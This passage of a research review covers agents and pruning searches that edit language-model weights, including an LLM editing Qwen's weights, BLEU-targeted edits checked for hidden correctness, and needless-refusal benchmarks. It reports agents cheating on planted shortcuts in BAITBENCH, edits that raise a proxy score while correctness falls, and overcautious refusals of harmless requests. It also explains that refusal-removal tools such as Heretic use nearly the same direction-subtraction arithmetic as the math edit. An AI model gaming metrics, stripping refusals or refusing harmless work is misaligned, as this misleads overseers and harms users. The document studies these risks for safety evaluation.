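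Bunching makes it less likely that luck will produce any perfect scores. If the settings were independent, at least one perfect score would be almost certain. If the eight shares within each layer always gave the same result but the layers were independent, the search would have only 32 separate chances, and the probability of at least one perfect score would be 97%. With five separate chances, it would be 43%.

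Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that similarity between image classifiers helps protect against misleading scores when a test set is reused. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Accounting for this similarity allowed about four times as many models to share a test set with the same guarantee against misleading scores. Two edits of the same language model probably agree even more often than two separately trained classifiers.

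Ten questions are also better for detecting serious damage than for ranking good settings. A setting with a true accuracy of 50% scores ten out of ten about once in 1,000 attempts, so a perfect score makes it very unlikely that the edit has ruined the model for the task. A setting with 80% accuracy gets a perfect score about once in nine attempts, and one with 85% does so only about twice as often, so a perfect score is only weak evidence of which good setting is best.

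### Why the accuracy gains are real

Ali and colleagues measured the gains in the table on separate test sets of 500 to about 14,000 questions, so luck in the search can't explain them. Llama-3.1-8B gained seven points on BoolQ. With 3,270 test questions, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies on that benchmark is about one point. Some of the smaller gains could be chance, such as Qwen's improvement on Balanced COPA, which amounts to three questions out of 500, and Llama-2's gain of 0.67 points on NLI.

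On SST2, pruning layer 10 of Llama-2 cut the error rate from 20% to 0% on the ten selection examples, but only from 11.13% to 6.46% on the test set. (The results table implies a slightly higher starting test error of 11.37%.) The ten examples therefore overstated the gain by about 15 points. Of those, 6.5 arose because the edited model happened to do better on the ten examples than on the test set, and the rest because the unedited model happened to do worse on them. Layer 10 also had the lowest test error of any layer, so the ten examples still led the search to a good choice.

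The result didn't depend heavily on the choice of ten examples. Over five random draws, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.93% on BoolQ, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. Using 50 or 100 examples gave similar averages of 82.57% and 82.43%.

The kind of example mattered more. When Ali and colleagues used only questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered wrongly, the edit for SST2 lowered test accuracy from 88.87% to 87.50%. When they used only questions it had answered correctly, BoolQ accuracy rose to 85.25%, about ten points above the unedited model. No setting could beat the unedited model on questions it had already answered correctly, so the search could only reject harmful settings. This suggests that much of the gain came from deleting high-scoring neurons wherever that did no harm, and relatively little from choosing the setting precisely.

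The published gains may be slightly overstated, because Ali and colleagues may have chosen ten examples after seeing the test results. On Llama-2, ten examples gave better test results than five or twenty, with 78.12% on BoolQ compared with 76.23% for twenty. The gain with twenty examples would still be 5.7 points. Other edits may not improve held-out results, as Koltcov and colleagues' pruned emotion models showed.

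### What ten questions can't tell apart

Neither the selection questions nor the test sets cover safety. Their prompts call for a letter, a label, or "yes" or "no", while a refusal is usually a longer reply to an open request. An edited model could therefore lose most of its refusals and still do well on all six tasks. Wei and colleagues removed refusal from Llama-2-7B-chat, among other models, with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

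The four models also have different amounts of safety behaviour to lose. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that unedited Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 refused only 16% to 18% of the harmful requests in the standard AdvBench collection. A refusal test could therefore show only a small decline in Mistral, however much an edit had damaged its refusal mechanism.

It isn't clear whether these edits would make the model more or less safe. A neuron that makes the model more confident about "yes" on BoolQ might also make it more confident about the opening words of a refusal. Deleting that neuron could then make refusals less reliable, but it could equally make the model less confident about the opening words of a harmful answer.

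Many different edits give nearly the same accuracy, and those edits could differ in safety. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 80.80% and 82.32% at every pruning level from 10% of the chosen layer's neurons (about 1,400) to 35% (about 5,000). If that layer contained neurons needed for refusal, the largest edit would probably remove many more of them than the smallest, even though the two differ in accuracy by at most about 1.5 points.

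Settings with nearly equal scores can also lie in different layers. If refusal depended mainly on four of the 32 layers and the 27 perfect scores were spread evenly across all 32, about three of those scores would come from edits to the four refusal layers. Scores on the ten questions would not steer the search away from those edits.

The similar accuracy of the five random draws on BoolQ also doesn't show that they deleted the same neurons, or even neurons in the same layer. With 100 examples, the standard deviation fell to 0.02 points, less than the change in accuracy from one test question, so those five runs probably made the same edit or nearly the same one. A larger selection set may therefore make the edit more reproducible even when it doesn't improve accuracy. If so, a team could learn more about the other runs from a safety test of one.

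Research on fine-tuning suggests that models that look equivalent on the target task may differ in safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that seemingly minor choices in the training set-up affected safety measurements, often substantially. Fine-tuning usually changes many more weights than pruning part of one layer, so the safety differences between pruned models may be smaller.

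If 27 settings tie for the top score, a team could test each one for harmful compliance and false refusals and keep the safest, without losing any accuracy that the ten questions can detect. It would then need to retest that setting on new prompts, because luck inflates the best of 27 safety scores too.

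## A language model edits another model's weights to improve its mathematics

In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model inspects another network's weights, looks for a fault and writes an edit to correct it, whereas Ali and colleagues' search follows a fixed procedure. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues introduced the term in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* on 2 November 2026. Their best-known example is the Qwen edit that Franzen reported, in which GPT-6 Astra changed 131,072 weights. The edit raised Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 and roughly tripled its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

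Within weeks, other researchers reproduced the edit, audited it and matched its results with simpler methods. Their work explains the gain in mathematics well but provides much less information about safety.

### What Astra could see and test

In some of Takehi and colleagues' eight experiments, Astra read the raw weights of very small networks as text. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the Qwen edit worked differently. Astra wrote Python programs to analyse the weights and could run Qwen up to 50 times, each time on a batch of problems or texts. Franzen reports that the search took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage.

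Astra's task was to make Qwen better at mathematics. Its instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem but didn't explain how to fix it, according to *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Looping was the main problem. On 93% of MATH-500 questions, Qwen repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

The selection set consisted of problems from the training data of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K (a collection of school word problems). *Self-WSP* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that Astra never saw the test sets, so the gains on MATH-500 and GSM8K's test questions are held-out results. IFEval was further removed from the search because it measures an ability that Astra wasn't trying to improve.

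Astra made one edit under each of three budgets. The table combines figures from Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) and Maier's *Weight-Space Programming* (2026). All results are percentages.

| Runs of Qwen allowed | MATH-500 | MATH-500 answers that hit the limit | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9 | 93.0 | 21.0 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 87.2 | 49.0 |
| 25 | 14.1 | 86.4 | 39.9 |
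| 50 | 48.1 | 33.1 | 62.3 |

The edit made with ten runs was chosen for mathematics, but it raised MATH-500 by only 4.4 points and IFEval, which the search didn't score, by 28. This side effect was welcome, but a harmful one could be just as large and leave the mathematics score almost unchanged. Maier also notes that each budget had only one search, so it is unknown how much a second would have differed.

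### Subtracting a loop direction

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes Astra's steps based on the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing a piece of productive reasoning with a looping version of it. It ran the eight texts through Qwen and recorded the residual stream. It then subtracted the average over the productive texts from the average over the looping ones and scaled the result to length one to get a "loop direction" $u$.

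Astra then changed the output columns of neurons in layers 15 and 19. Each column $d_j$ became

$$d_j' = d_j - \alpha\,(u^\top d_j)\,u.$$

The number $u^\top d_j$ is how much neuron $j$ adds along the loop direction $u$ when its activation is 1. The edit removes that component when $\alpha = 1$, and reverses it and makes it five times as large when $\alpha = 6$.

On the practice problems, the unedited model scored about 9%. Removing the component from every neuron in the two layers raised accuracy to 33%, and setting $\alpha = 3$ raised it to 48%. A random direction gave 12.5%, so most of the improvement came from the choice of $u$. The final edit used $\alpha = 6$ on only the 64 neurons per layer that wrote most strongly along $u$ in looping text, and scored 55%. Each neuron's column has 1,024 weights, so the edit changed 131,072 weights across 128 neurons, about 0.15% of the model's neurons.

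Every change is a multiple of $u$, so the edit amounts to steering along $u$, with a strength that depends on how active the edited neurons are. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion and call the edit a special case of known steering methods. They could make it more effective by training a separate vector to set the strength.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, compares the procedure to that of Heretic, a tool for removing refusals from open models. Heretic also computes a direction from contrasting texts and weakens what the weights write along it. The arithmetic is nearly the same whether the direction represents looping or refusal, so it doesn't determine by itself whether Astra's edit is safe. The edit's safety depends on what else in the model uses $u$ and on when the 128 neurons are active.

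### A repair for one way of running the model

Takehi and colleagues tested Qwen in its thinking mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Qwen's developers ship the model with this mode off and warn that it is prone to loops. They also recommend a temperature of 1.0 for thinking mode, and the MIT team used 0.6. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and low values make repetition more likely.)

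One day after the post appeared, a GitHub user ran the unedited model with thinking off and the same token limit. According to Novaknown, the model scored between 44.0% and 51.7% on MATH-500, depending on how the answers were counted. Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) made the comparison systematically in *Steering Out of the Loop*, with four samples per problem in most settings. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the average length of a MATH-500 answer.

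| Setting | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Tokens per MATH-500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, thinking on | 7.6 | 13.7 | 30,900 |
| Unedited, limit raised to 81,920 tokens | 9.6 | – | 74,900 |
| Unedited, temperature 1.0 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 29,600 |
| Unedited, thinking stopped when a loop appears | 33.6 | 53.0 | 10,900 |
| Unedited, thinking off | 48.6 | 58.1 | 8,300 |
| Astra's edit, thinking on | 51.7 | 67.6 | 21,900 |

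Turning thinking off recovered 93% of the edit's gain on MATH-500 and 82% on GSM8K without changing any weights. Allowing longer outputs barely helped because the model kept looping.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the edit let Qwen solve problems that it couldn't solve before. They took the 426 MATH-500 problems on which the unedited model looped in all four samples, and gave that model 32 more samples per problem, spread over eight changes to how it generates text. The problems it then solved accounted for 97.7% of the edited model's correct answers on these 426 problems, so most of the gain was ability that Qwen already had. The edit also made single answers more reliable, by 3 to 9 points over the best of the eight changes, depending on the test.

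Takehi and colleagues accept much of this. They write that fixing loops lets the model finish answers it could already work out. When they tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, its score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. They also argue that turning thinking off raises the score without repairing the weights.

But the edit lowered scores when the model ran with thinking off. Novaknown describes a replication by Jonathan Coletti in which the edited model scored 2.2 points lower on MATH-500 than the unedited model (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3), 1.4 points lower on GSM8K and 1.7 points lower on IFEval. Both models had thinking off. In the GitHub user's test, the unedited model in that mode hit the token limit in only 0.3% of its answers, so there was almost no looping for the edit to repair. The MATH-500 drop is small and only just distinguishable from chance,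 but it suggests that the edit also affects text without loops, which could include refusals.

### Different edits with similar gains

Barry found that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, could replace most of Astra's search. The method finds the smallest edit that pushes looping tokens away from $u$ by at least a set amount while keeping the push on productive tokens below a small limit. With Astra's direction and layers, this took a couple of runs of about a minute each. The edit changed eight neurons per layer and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests. An edit found using a direction that Barry computed from Qwen's own answers scored 47.8%.

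A team could use Barry's method to help protect refusals by collecting tokens from them and requiring that the edit also push those tokens by no more than a small amount. This wouldn't guarantee unchanged behaviour, because a small push can sometimes change a close decision, and because the method allows violations at a penalty when it can't meet every requirement.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5 with the same three budgets. All three edits succeeded, raising the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 51.4%, 55.2% and 58.1%. Claude rescaled the last normalisation step before the output, which effectively raises the temperature, and adjusted how likely the model was to write "Wait" or the marker that ends its reasoning. None of the edits removed an internal direction. The rescaling alone produced about a third of the gain in mathematics and nearly all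 of the gain in instruction following.

Chen and colleagues found that helpfulness and safety share neurons, so a large gain in instruction following, such as the tripled IFEval score, could be a warning sign that an edit has altered the model's balance between the two. But if a change of temperature can produce most of such a gain, the gain is only weak evidence that the balance has changed.

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra start again from the original Qwen model and forbade it to change the final normalisation and output layer. Three separate searches each produced a mathematics edit in the last layer's feed-forward block, but the edits had little else in common. The most successful one changed 1,023 weights, all in a single neuron's output column.

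| Edit | Where | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | 128 neurons in layers 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 40.2 |
| Barry, with Astra's direction | 16 neurons in the same layers | 16,291 | 44.7 |
| Kundu, 50 runs | Final normalisation and output | – | 51.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, first search | One neuron in the last layer | 1,023 | 29.45 |
| Hu and colleagues, second search | Last layer | 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
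| Hu and colleagues, third search | Last layer | 1,981,083 | 27.30 |

The number of weights an edit changes is a poor predictor of its effect. The second search changed about a thousand times as many weights as the first but improved mathematics only about a sixth as much. There is no reason to expect the number of changed weights to predict the effect on refusal any better.

These edits would probably also differ in their effects on safety. Claude's rescaling applies to every token, including those in refusals, and makes unlikely continuations more likely, as raising the temperature does. A model that refuses a request 99% of the time at a low temperature might refuse less often at a higher one. Barry's edit should do little when the model isn't looping.

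### How far the effects reach

Hu and colleagues ran 16 searches across seven benchmarks and two sizes of Qwen. The single-neuron edit chosen for mathematics also raised the small model's score on SciBench, a set of university science problems, from 1.38% to 21.48%. An edit that Astra chose for SciBench reached only 18.49%. The mathematics edit also raised the model's IFEval score by 12 points, compared with 37 for the edit chosen for that test. A single fault that lowered the model's scores on all these tests could explain such broad gains.

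The larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, already scored 97.70% on MATH-500. One candidate edit gained almost 30 points on Astra's development problems but lost 0.35 points on the held-out test, and Astra discarded it. In six of the 16 searches, Astra kept the original weights. Large development gains could also fail to carry over on the small model, where an edit for scientific coding gained 39 points in development and nothing on the test.

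Repairing a fault may generalise more easily than adding an ability. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), Astra wrote simple skills into Qwen2.5-0.5B, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. In 18 runs, Astra's prompt described a test with one wording of the question. The edited models averaged 92.6% on that wording but 12.8%, 4.7% and 19.0% on three others. In another 18 runs, the prompt described all four wordings, and average scores ranged from 59.0% to 84.7%. The examples, budget and rules were the same in both sets of runs.

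A team that added a refusal test to the editor's instructions could run into the same problem. The edited model might pass with the wording the editor expected and fail with other wordings. The team would need to withhold some wordings and some requests from the editor.

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes two benchmarks for models that edit weights. WeightBench has 42 tasks in reading, fixing, writing and compressing weights and in recognising impossible requests. IWIBench tests edits to the behaviour of a single language model in 30 episodes. WeightBench gives each model one or two attempts at a task, which is too few to measure reliability when results vary as much as they did in Hu and colleagues' three mathematics searches. With that much variation, an agent that gained 29 points on one attempt could gain 5 on the next.

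In *Self-WSP*, Qwen3.5-0.8B edits its own weights. The system shows the model precomputed information about its weights, and the model proposes one or two changes at a time. Each kept change affects both how the model solves problems and how it proposes the next edit. Side effects could build up over many edits. If each of ten kept edits reduced refusals by two percentage points, a test run after each edit that could detect only drops of five points or more would miss all ten drops, although the total loss would be 20 points.

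### What the published tests measured

The replications mostly reused the tests that Franzen reported, none of which concerned safety. Yang and colleagues added multiple-choice questions on health and medicine, where the edit beat simply changing the temperature by only 1.5 points, a difference that could be chance. Hu and colleagues' seven benchmarks cover mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following, science, medicine and coding, but none tests refusal, honesty or harmlessness. The medical questions come closest to a safety test, since a model that loses medical knowledge becomes less truthful, but they don't test whether it would help someone make a poison. Goedecke's and Honnibal's critiques don't test the edited model.

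Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to identify which of two small Gemma models had learned to be sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Looking only at the weights, Astra failed in all four attempts. Claude succeeded in all six attempts in Kundu's experiment, which had a somewhat different set-up. Neither experiment measured whether an edit made Qwen more sycophantic, but Astra's failure suggests that an editor may not notice a change in honesty just by inspecting the weights it has written.

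Other researchers can test the edit's effect on safety directly, because the edited model is public on Hugging Face as RikiyaT's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-weight-space-programming*.

### Would repairing a malfunction leave refusals intact?

There are reasons to expect little harm. The edit made the model finish its reasoning, as its developers intended, and added few if any new mathematical abilities. If the same is true outside mathematics, the edit didn't teach Qwen anything dangerous. Users could also already avoid most loops by turning thinking off. The loop direction may have little to do with refusal, because two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.03.

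A low cosine would be only weak reassurance. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) used gradient descent to find another edit that stops Qwen's loops, in the attention blocks of the first three layers. Three of the four edited columns write vectors whose cosine with Astra's loop direction is at most 0.05. Two edits can therefore act along almost unrelated directions, in different layers, and still change the same behaviour, so an edit could also affect refusal indirectly.

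Astra's edit also does more than restore normal operation. With $\alpha = 6$, it goes beyond cancelling the edited neurons' contribution to looping and pushes the model away from looping. Qwen's developers trained and tested the model without that push. Coletti's results with thinking off suggest that the push has some effect on ordinary text.

A malfunction can also hide unsafe behaviour. Suppose a tester sends Qwen 1,000 harmful requests in thinking mode, and 10% of the answers it finishes give harmful help while the rest are refusals. If Qwen finishes only 7% of its answers, as on MATH-500, the tester will see 7 harmful answers and 63 refusals. If an edit raises the share of finished answers to 67% and changes nothing else, the tester will see 67 harmful answers and 603 refusals.

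In this example, the edit hasn't changed the model's inclination to refuse, but a user now receives harmful help almost ten times as often. A test that counts replies without a refusal phrase would make the edited model look much safer, because the count falls from 937 of 1,000 replies to 397. Most of the 937 lack a refusal because the model never finished. The real numbers would differ, since refusals are short and may rarely loop. An unfinished answer can also contain harmful details in its reasoning. Still, a tester would need to report finished refusals, harmful answers and unfinished answers separately.

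Completing the reasoning could also change the model's decision. A model that finishes its reasoning might recognise a harmful purpose it had missed and refuse. Its reasoning might equally lead it to comply, or to work out the missing step of a harmful procedure that it would otherwise not have reached. Edits like Claude's add further uncertainty because reasoning models often write "Wait" just before they reconsider. Making that word rarer could prevent some useless loops, but it could also stop the model from reconsidering some dangerous answers.

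When a user makes the same harmful request five times in slightly different words, a safe model refuses five times in much the same way. Astra computed its loop direction by contrasting repetitive text with normal text, so a conversation like this might activate the edited neurons and push the model away from repeating its refusal. This effect is speculative, and a test with only one request per conversation couldn't detect it.

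## An agent prunes and edits a model under a hidden correctness check

Astra's target was accuracy, so every gain meant more correct answers. Koltcov and colleagues had their agent edit Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to raise or preserve BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches a reference text and can rise without any improvement in the answers. Meanwhile, the researchers checked whether the model's solutions were correct and hid the results from the agent.

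The model had to solve three types of differential equation: second-order equations, equations with a polynomial on the right-hand side, and separable equations, whose two variables can be moved to opposite sides. The selection set had 50 problems of each type. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, could score candidates on the selection set up to 50 times per run and experiment freely on a separate pool of problems. The two held-out sets were a test set of 248 problems and a holdout set of 450.

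The agent had three tasks and attempted each one three times. It had to raise BLEU on second-order equations, delete as many neurons as possible, and delete as many whole layers as possible. Edits and repairs could change at most 131,072 weights, the size of Astra's edit.

### How a correct answer can score badly

BLEU, which comes from research on machine translation, is usually defined as

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\!\left(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\right)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

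Here $p_n$ is the share of the answer's $n$-symbol sequences that also appear in the reference. The first factor lowers the score when the answer's length $c$ is less than the reference's length $r$.

If the reference solution to $y' = 2x$ is `y = x^{2} + C_{1}`, written in the typesetting language LaTeX, a model that writes `y = x^2 + C_1` has given the same solution without the braces. If each symbol counts separately, the reference has 13 symbols and the answer has 9. The four shares are 1, 5/8, 3/7 and 1/6, the length factor is 0.64, and BLEU is 0.29. The wrong answer `y = x^{3} + C_{1}` scores 0.76 because it differs from the reference in only one symbol. The exact scores depend on how the software splits the text, but missing braces can lower the score more than a wrong exponent does.

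Such differences don't affect the hidden check, which substitutes the model's solution into the equation and tests whether the equation holds. But the check works only on a finished formula that the software can read. The model wrote only 18% to 39% of its answers to separable equations in that form, so the check provides little information about that type.

### Higher scores without more correct answers

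In all three runs of the first task, the agent worked out that BLEU depended on notation and changed the notation, using a different method each time. In the first run, it used gradient descent to adjust the output columns of 64 neurons in layers 15 and 19. In the second, it changed two rows of the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token. In the third, it trained a detector on 85 neurons in the last layer to recognise when the model was about to write or omit a brace. It then added a vector favouring the brace to those neurons' output columns, so that the steering acts only when the detector fires.

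The table shows the results for second-order equations on the held-out sets.

| Edit | Weights changed | BLEU gain, test set | Correct, test set | Correct, holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 81% | 83–84% |
| First run | 98,304 | 32% | 76% | 80% |
| Second run | 3,072 | 29% | 82% | 84% |
| Third run | 130,335 | 24% | 83% | 85% |

BLEU also rose on the polynomial equations, by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5. After the second run's edit, 28 of the 50 polynomial answers in the selection set matched the reference word for word. But the model solved no more second-order equations than before.

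Testing on held-out problems alone would not have revealed this, because the BLEU gain carried over to both held-out sets. New problems don't help when the score measures the wrong thing, because they are scored the same way.

Some misleading gains disappear on new data. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents modelling tasks with planted shortcuts that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. Their judges classified 57.1% of the runs as cheating. Hidden data exposes such shortcuts, but the change of notation raises the score on every problem, so only a second measure could show that the mathematics hadn't improved. Koltcov and colleagues' agent wasn't cheating, since they had asked it to raise BLEU.

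Koltcov and colleagues then varied the strength of the first run's edit. At 1.5 times the original strength, BLEU on the second-order equations in the selection set was 0.542, still above the unedited model's 0.461. But only 40% of the solutions were correct, down from 88%.

A slightly different target could have led the agent to cause that damage. Averaged over the three types of equation, BLEU was 0.44 at the original strength and 0.55 at 1.25 times that strength. An agent searching for the best average would have chosen the stronger edit, which left only 64% of second-order solutions correct, compared with 80% at the original strength.

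### Random edits and a prompt instruction

Random edits of the same size in the same layers changed BLEU on second-order equations by at most about 0.007. The agent's edits raised BLEU on the same problems by 13 to 19 times as much as the best random edit, so the gains came from the directions the agent had found, not just from disturbing those layers.

Correctness, the hidden measure, ranged from 82% to 90% on the selection set after random edits. The agent's edits lowered it from 88% to between 80% and 84%. This drop is weak evidence of damage because the two ranges overlap and, with 50 problems, a single answer changes the result by two points.

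Koltcov and colleagues also tried asking for the reference notation in the prompt. BLEU on the test set didn't rise, even when the prompt included two sample answers, and none of the 119 second-order answers had the constant in the requested form. The share of correct solutions fell from 80% to between 72% and 74%.

### Deleting neurons and layers within a BLEU limit

In the pruning task, the agent had to keep BLEU within 0.01 of the original on each type of equation. Each run produced a mask, a list of neurons to delete. The table shows how many second-order equations the pruned models solved.

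| Neurons deleted | Correct, selection set | Correct, test set | Correct, holdout set | Met the BLEU limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 81% | 84% | – |
| 22% | 72% | 68% | 81% | On selection and holdout sets |
| 15% | 84% | 76% | 79% | On all three sets |
| 12.5% | 86% | 79% | 90% | On all three sets |

With the 22% mask, BLEU for second-order equations on the selection set fell only from 0.461 to 0.457, while the number of correct solutions fell from 44 to 36 out of 50. The agent had no sign of this loss. Correctness on polynomial equations rose from 92% to 100%, so a check limited to those would have missed the problem.

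The size of the loss is uncertain. On the test set, the mask narrowly missed the BLEU limit and correctness was 13 points lower, but on the holdout set the difference was only three points. Over the two held-out sets together, correctness was about seven points lower with the mask. A hidden check with 50 problems can flag a possible loss, but measuring its size takes more problems.

Koltcov and colleagues compared the agent's masks with standard pruning masks, which deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the neurons in every layer. They selected these neurons at random or by one of two common importance scores. None of the standard masks met the BLEU limit. The agent had an advantage in this comparison because it could choose how much to delete from each layer and try several masks.

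Random pruning had the most uneven effect on BLEU and correctness. Deleting 5% of the neurons in each layer lowered BLEU by 0.025 and correctness from 88% to 48%. Ali and colleagues had found that random pruning within one layer barely affected accuracy on short answers. Correctness may have fallen much more here because solving an equation takes many steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the solution.

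The worst hidden loss came in one run of the third task, when the agent deleted layer 5 and then edited other weights to make the model's answers resemble the reference answers. BLEU rose by 0.462 on polynomial equations and by 0.135 on separable ones, but fell by 0.179 on second-order equations. The model no longer solved any second-order equation correctly.

This edit failed the limit because the limit applied to each type separately. Average BLEU over the three types rose by 0.14, so the edit would have passed a limit on the average. But the separate limits didn't reveal that correctness on polynomial equations fell from 92% to 60%, because BLEU on that type more than doubled.

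The other two runs also deleted layer 5, and their repairs met the limit on the selection set but missed it on both held-out sets. In all, three of the agent's eight final edits for the equation tasks failed on the test set, another instance of the winner's curse. All three had passed on the selection set by less than one problem's worth of BLEU.

### Two masks that share 86 neurons

The 15% and 12.5% masks deleted 37,632 and 31,360 neurons, but only 86 neurons were in both. Two random masks of those sizes would share about 4,700. The overlap is small because one run deleted mainly from the last seven layers and none from the first seven, while the other deleted 58% of the neurons in the first six layers and almost none elsewhere. The agent also drew opposite conclusions in the two runs about which layers were most important to keep.

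Other research makes it less surprising that such different masks can score about the same. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for small sets of connections that let GPT-2 do a grammar task with all its other connections switched off. They found two sets that each had more than 1,100 connections and gave 100% accuracy, but shared only 96 connections. If a model has several ways to do a task, an edit can remove one and leave the score unchanged.

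The pruned models may also solve different problems despite their similar scores. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds on the share of problems that two models both solve. For accuracies $A$ and $B$, that share is at least $A + B - 1$ and at most the smaller of the two. The two pruned models scored 84% and 86% on the selection set, so they could both solve anywhere from 70% to 84% of its problems. On the holdout set their accuracies were 79% and 90%, a gap that would be unusual by chance alone, although both masks had met the BLEU limit.

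The differences may fall on particular kinds of input. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) pruned two older types of language model and found that the damage was concentrated in a subset of examples, which tended to be longer and more complex. Average accuracy hid much of this damage. Harmful requests could be another such subset, and the equation problems don't include any.

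If refusal in this model depended mainly on the last seven layers, the 15% mask might seriously weaken it by deleting 41% of the neurons there, while the 12.5% mask, which keeps nearly all of them, might hardly affect it. A team comparing the masks only by BLEU would have no reason to prefer the safer one.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general problem. A procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use.

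### Emotion labels: a substantive gain

A higher score can reflect a real improvement. In a second set of experiments, the agent edited the same model to label comments with one of seven emotions. The unedited model labeled only 8.4% of the test comments correctly, below the 14% expected from guessing, partly because most of its answers didn't name any of the seven emotions.

Three edits raised its accuracy to between 39% and 45%. The target score, macro-F1, weights all seven emotions equally and penalises both missed and mistaken labels. Macro-F1 rose from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451 on the test set, and from 0.175 to between 0.455 and 0.476 on the holdout set.

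The improvement came from more than a change of format, since macro-F1 stayed at 0.101 after a control edit that made the model give a valid label every time without helping it choose the right one. The model's internal state already contained information about the emotion, but this rarely affected its answer. In two of its edits, the agent trained a simple classifier on that state and wrote it into the output weights for words such as "fear" and "joy". Koltcov and colleagues got a similar result (0.424 on the test set) when they wrote a standard regression into the same weights without using an agent.

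The agent raised the score it was given in both experiments. The emotion edits were useful because macro-F1 measures what the researchers wanted, whereas BLEU measures it only loosely. But even a real gain doesn't show how the edits affect other behaviour. The model uses the edited output weights in every reply, and the edits deliberately make the emotion words more likely. If this also happened on harmful requests, the model might answer some of them with "fear", which a simple count of refusal phrases would count as a failure to refuse.

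### From correctness to safety

Koltcov and colleagues didn't test refusal, honesty or harmlessness, so their results don't show that any of these edits made the model less safe. They do show how an edit can damage a property that the search doesn't measure, in this case correctness, without lowering the target score.

Refusal is probably less protected by the BLEU score than correctness was. BLEU and correctness are measured on the same answers, so an edit that makes the model produce nonsense lowers both. The random 20% mask did this, and on second-order equations BLEU fell to 0.016 and correctness to zero. But a model could stop refusing altogether without changing any of its answers to equations.

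Some of the edits probably pose little risk, however. The third notation edit depends on a detector for upcoming braces, which fired wrongly in only 0.3% of cases on the pool. A refusal in ordinary prose contains no formulas, so this edit should hardly affect it, whereas a pruning mask affects every prompt.

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about safety in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*. They deleted two to seven layers from each of four small chat models. Before any repair, the models' refusal rates on unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. Performance on function calling and mathematics also collapsed, so a search for higher accuracy would have rejected these models.

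Refusal is also harder to check than a solution to an equation. Dhoka and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. One of the researchers also labelled 240 replies by hand, and the two methods agreed on 92% of them. They didn't judge whether the replies that complied with unsafe prompts gave any harmful help.

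## Edits that reduce needless refusals

An edit can also target refusal directly. Developers often want a model to refuse less, because safety training tends to make models refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. An overcautious model may refuse because of the word "kill", and strengthening its safety training can make such mistakes more common. These needless refusals make the model less useful and, as *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) points out, reduce users' trust in it.

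The target score for an edit that reduces needless refusals is a safety measure, so a loss of safety should be easier to notice, unless the test contains only harmless prompts. In that case, a model that has stopped refusing altogether gets the same score as one with better judgement.

### Why XSTest has two halves

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that can tell these models apart. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others use violent figures of speech, ask about weapons in video games, or ask for the definition of a crime.

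The other 200 prompts are unsafe, and the researchers made them by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, the question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. Most unsafe prompts have one safe counterpart, but those about discrimination and privacy have two each, so there are more safe prompts than unsafe ones.

The unsafe prompts are necessary because a model that rarely refuses safe prompts may also comply with unsafe ones. An early version of Mistral-7B refused only four of the 250 safe prompts, even counting partial refusals, but fully complied with 64% of the unsafe ones. Llama-2-70B-chat, run with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and didn't fully comply with any unsafe prompt.

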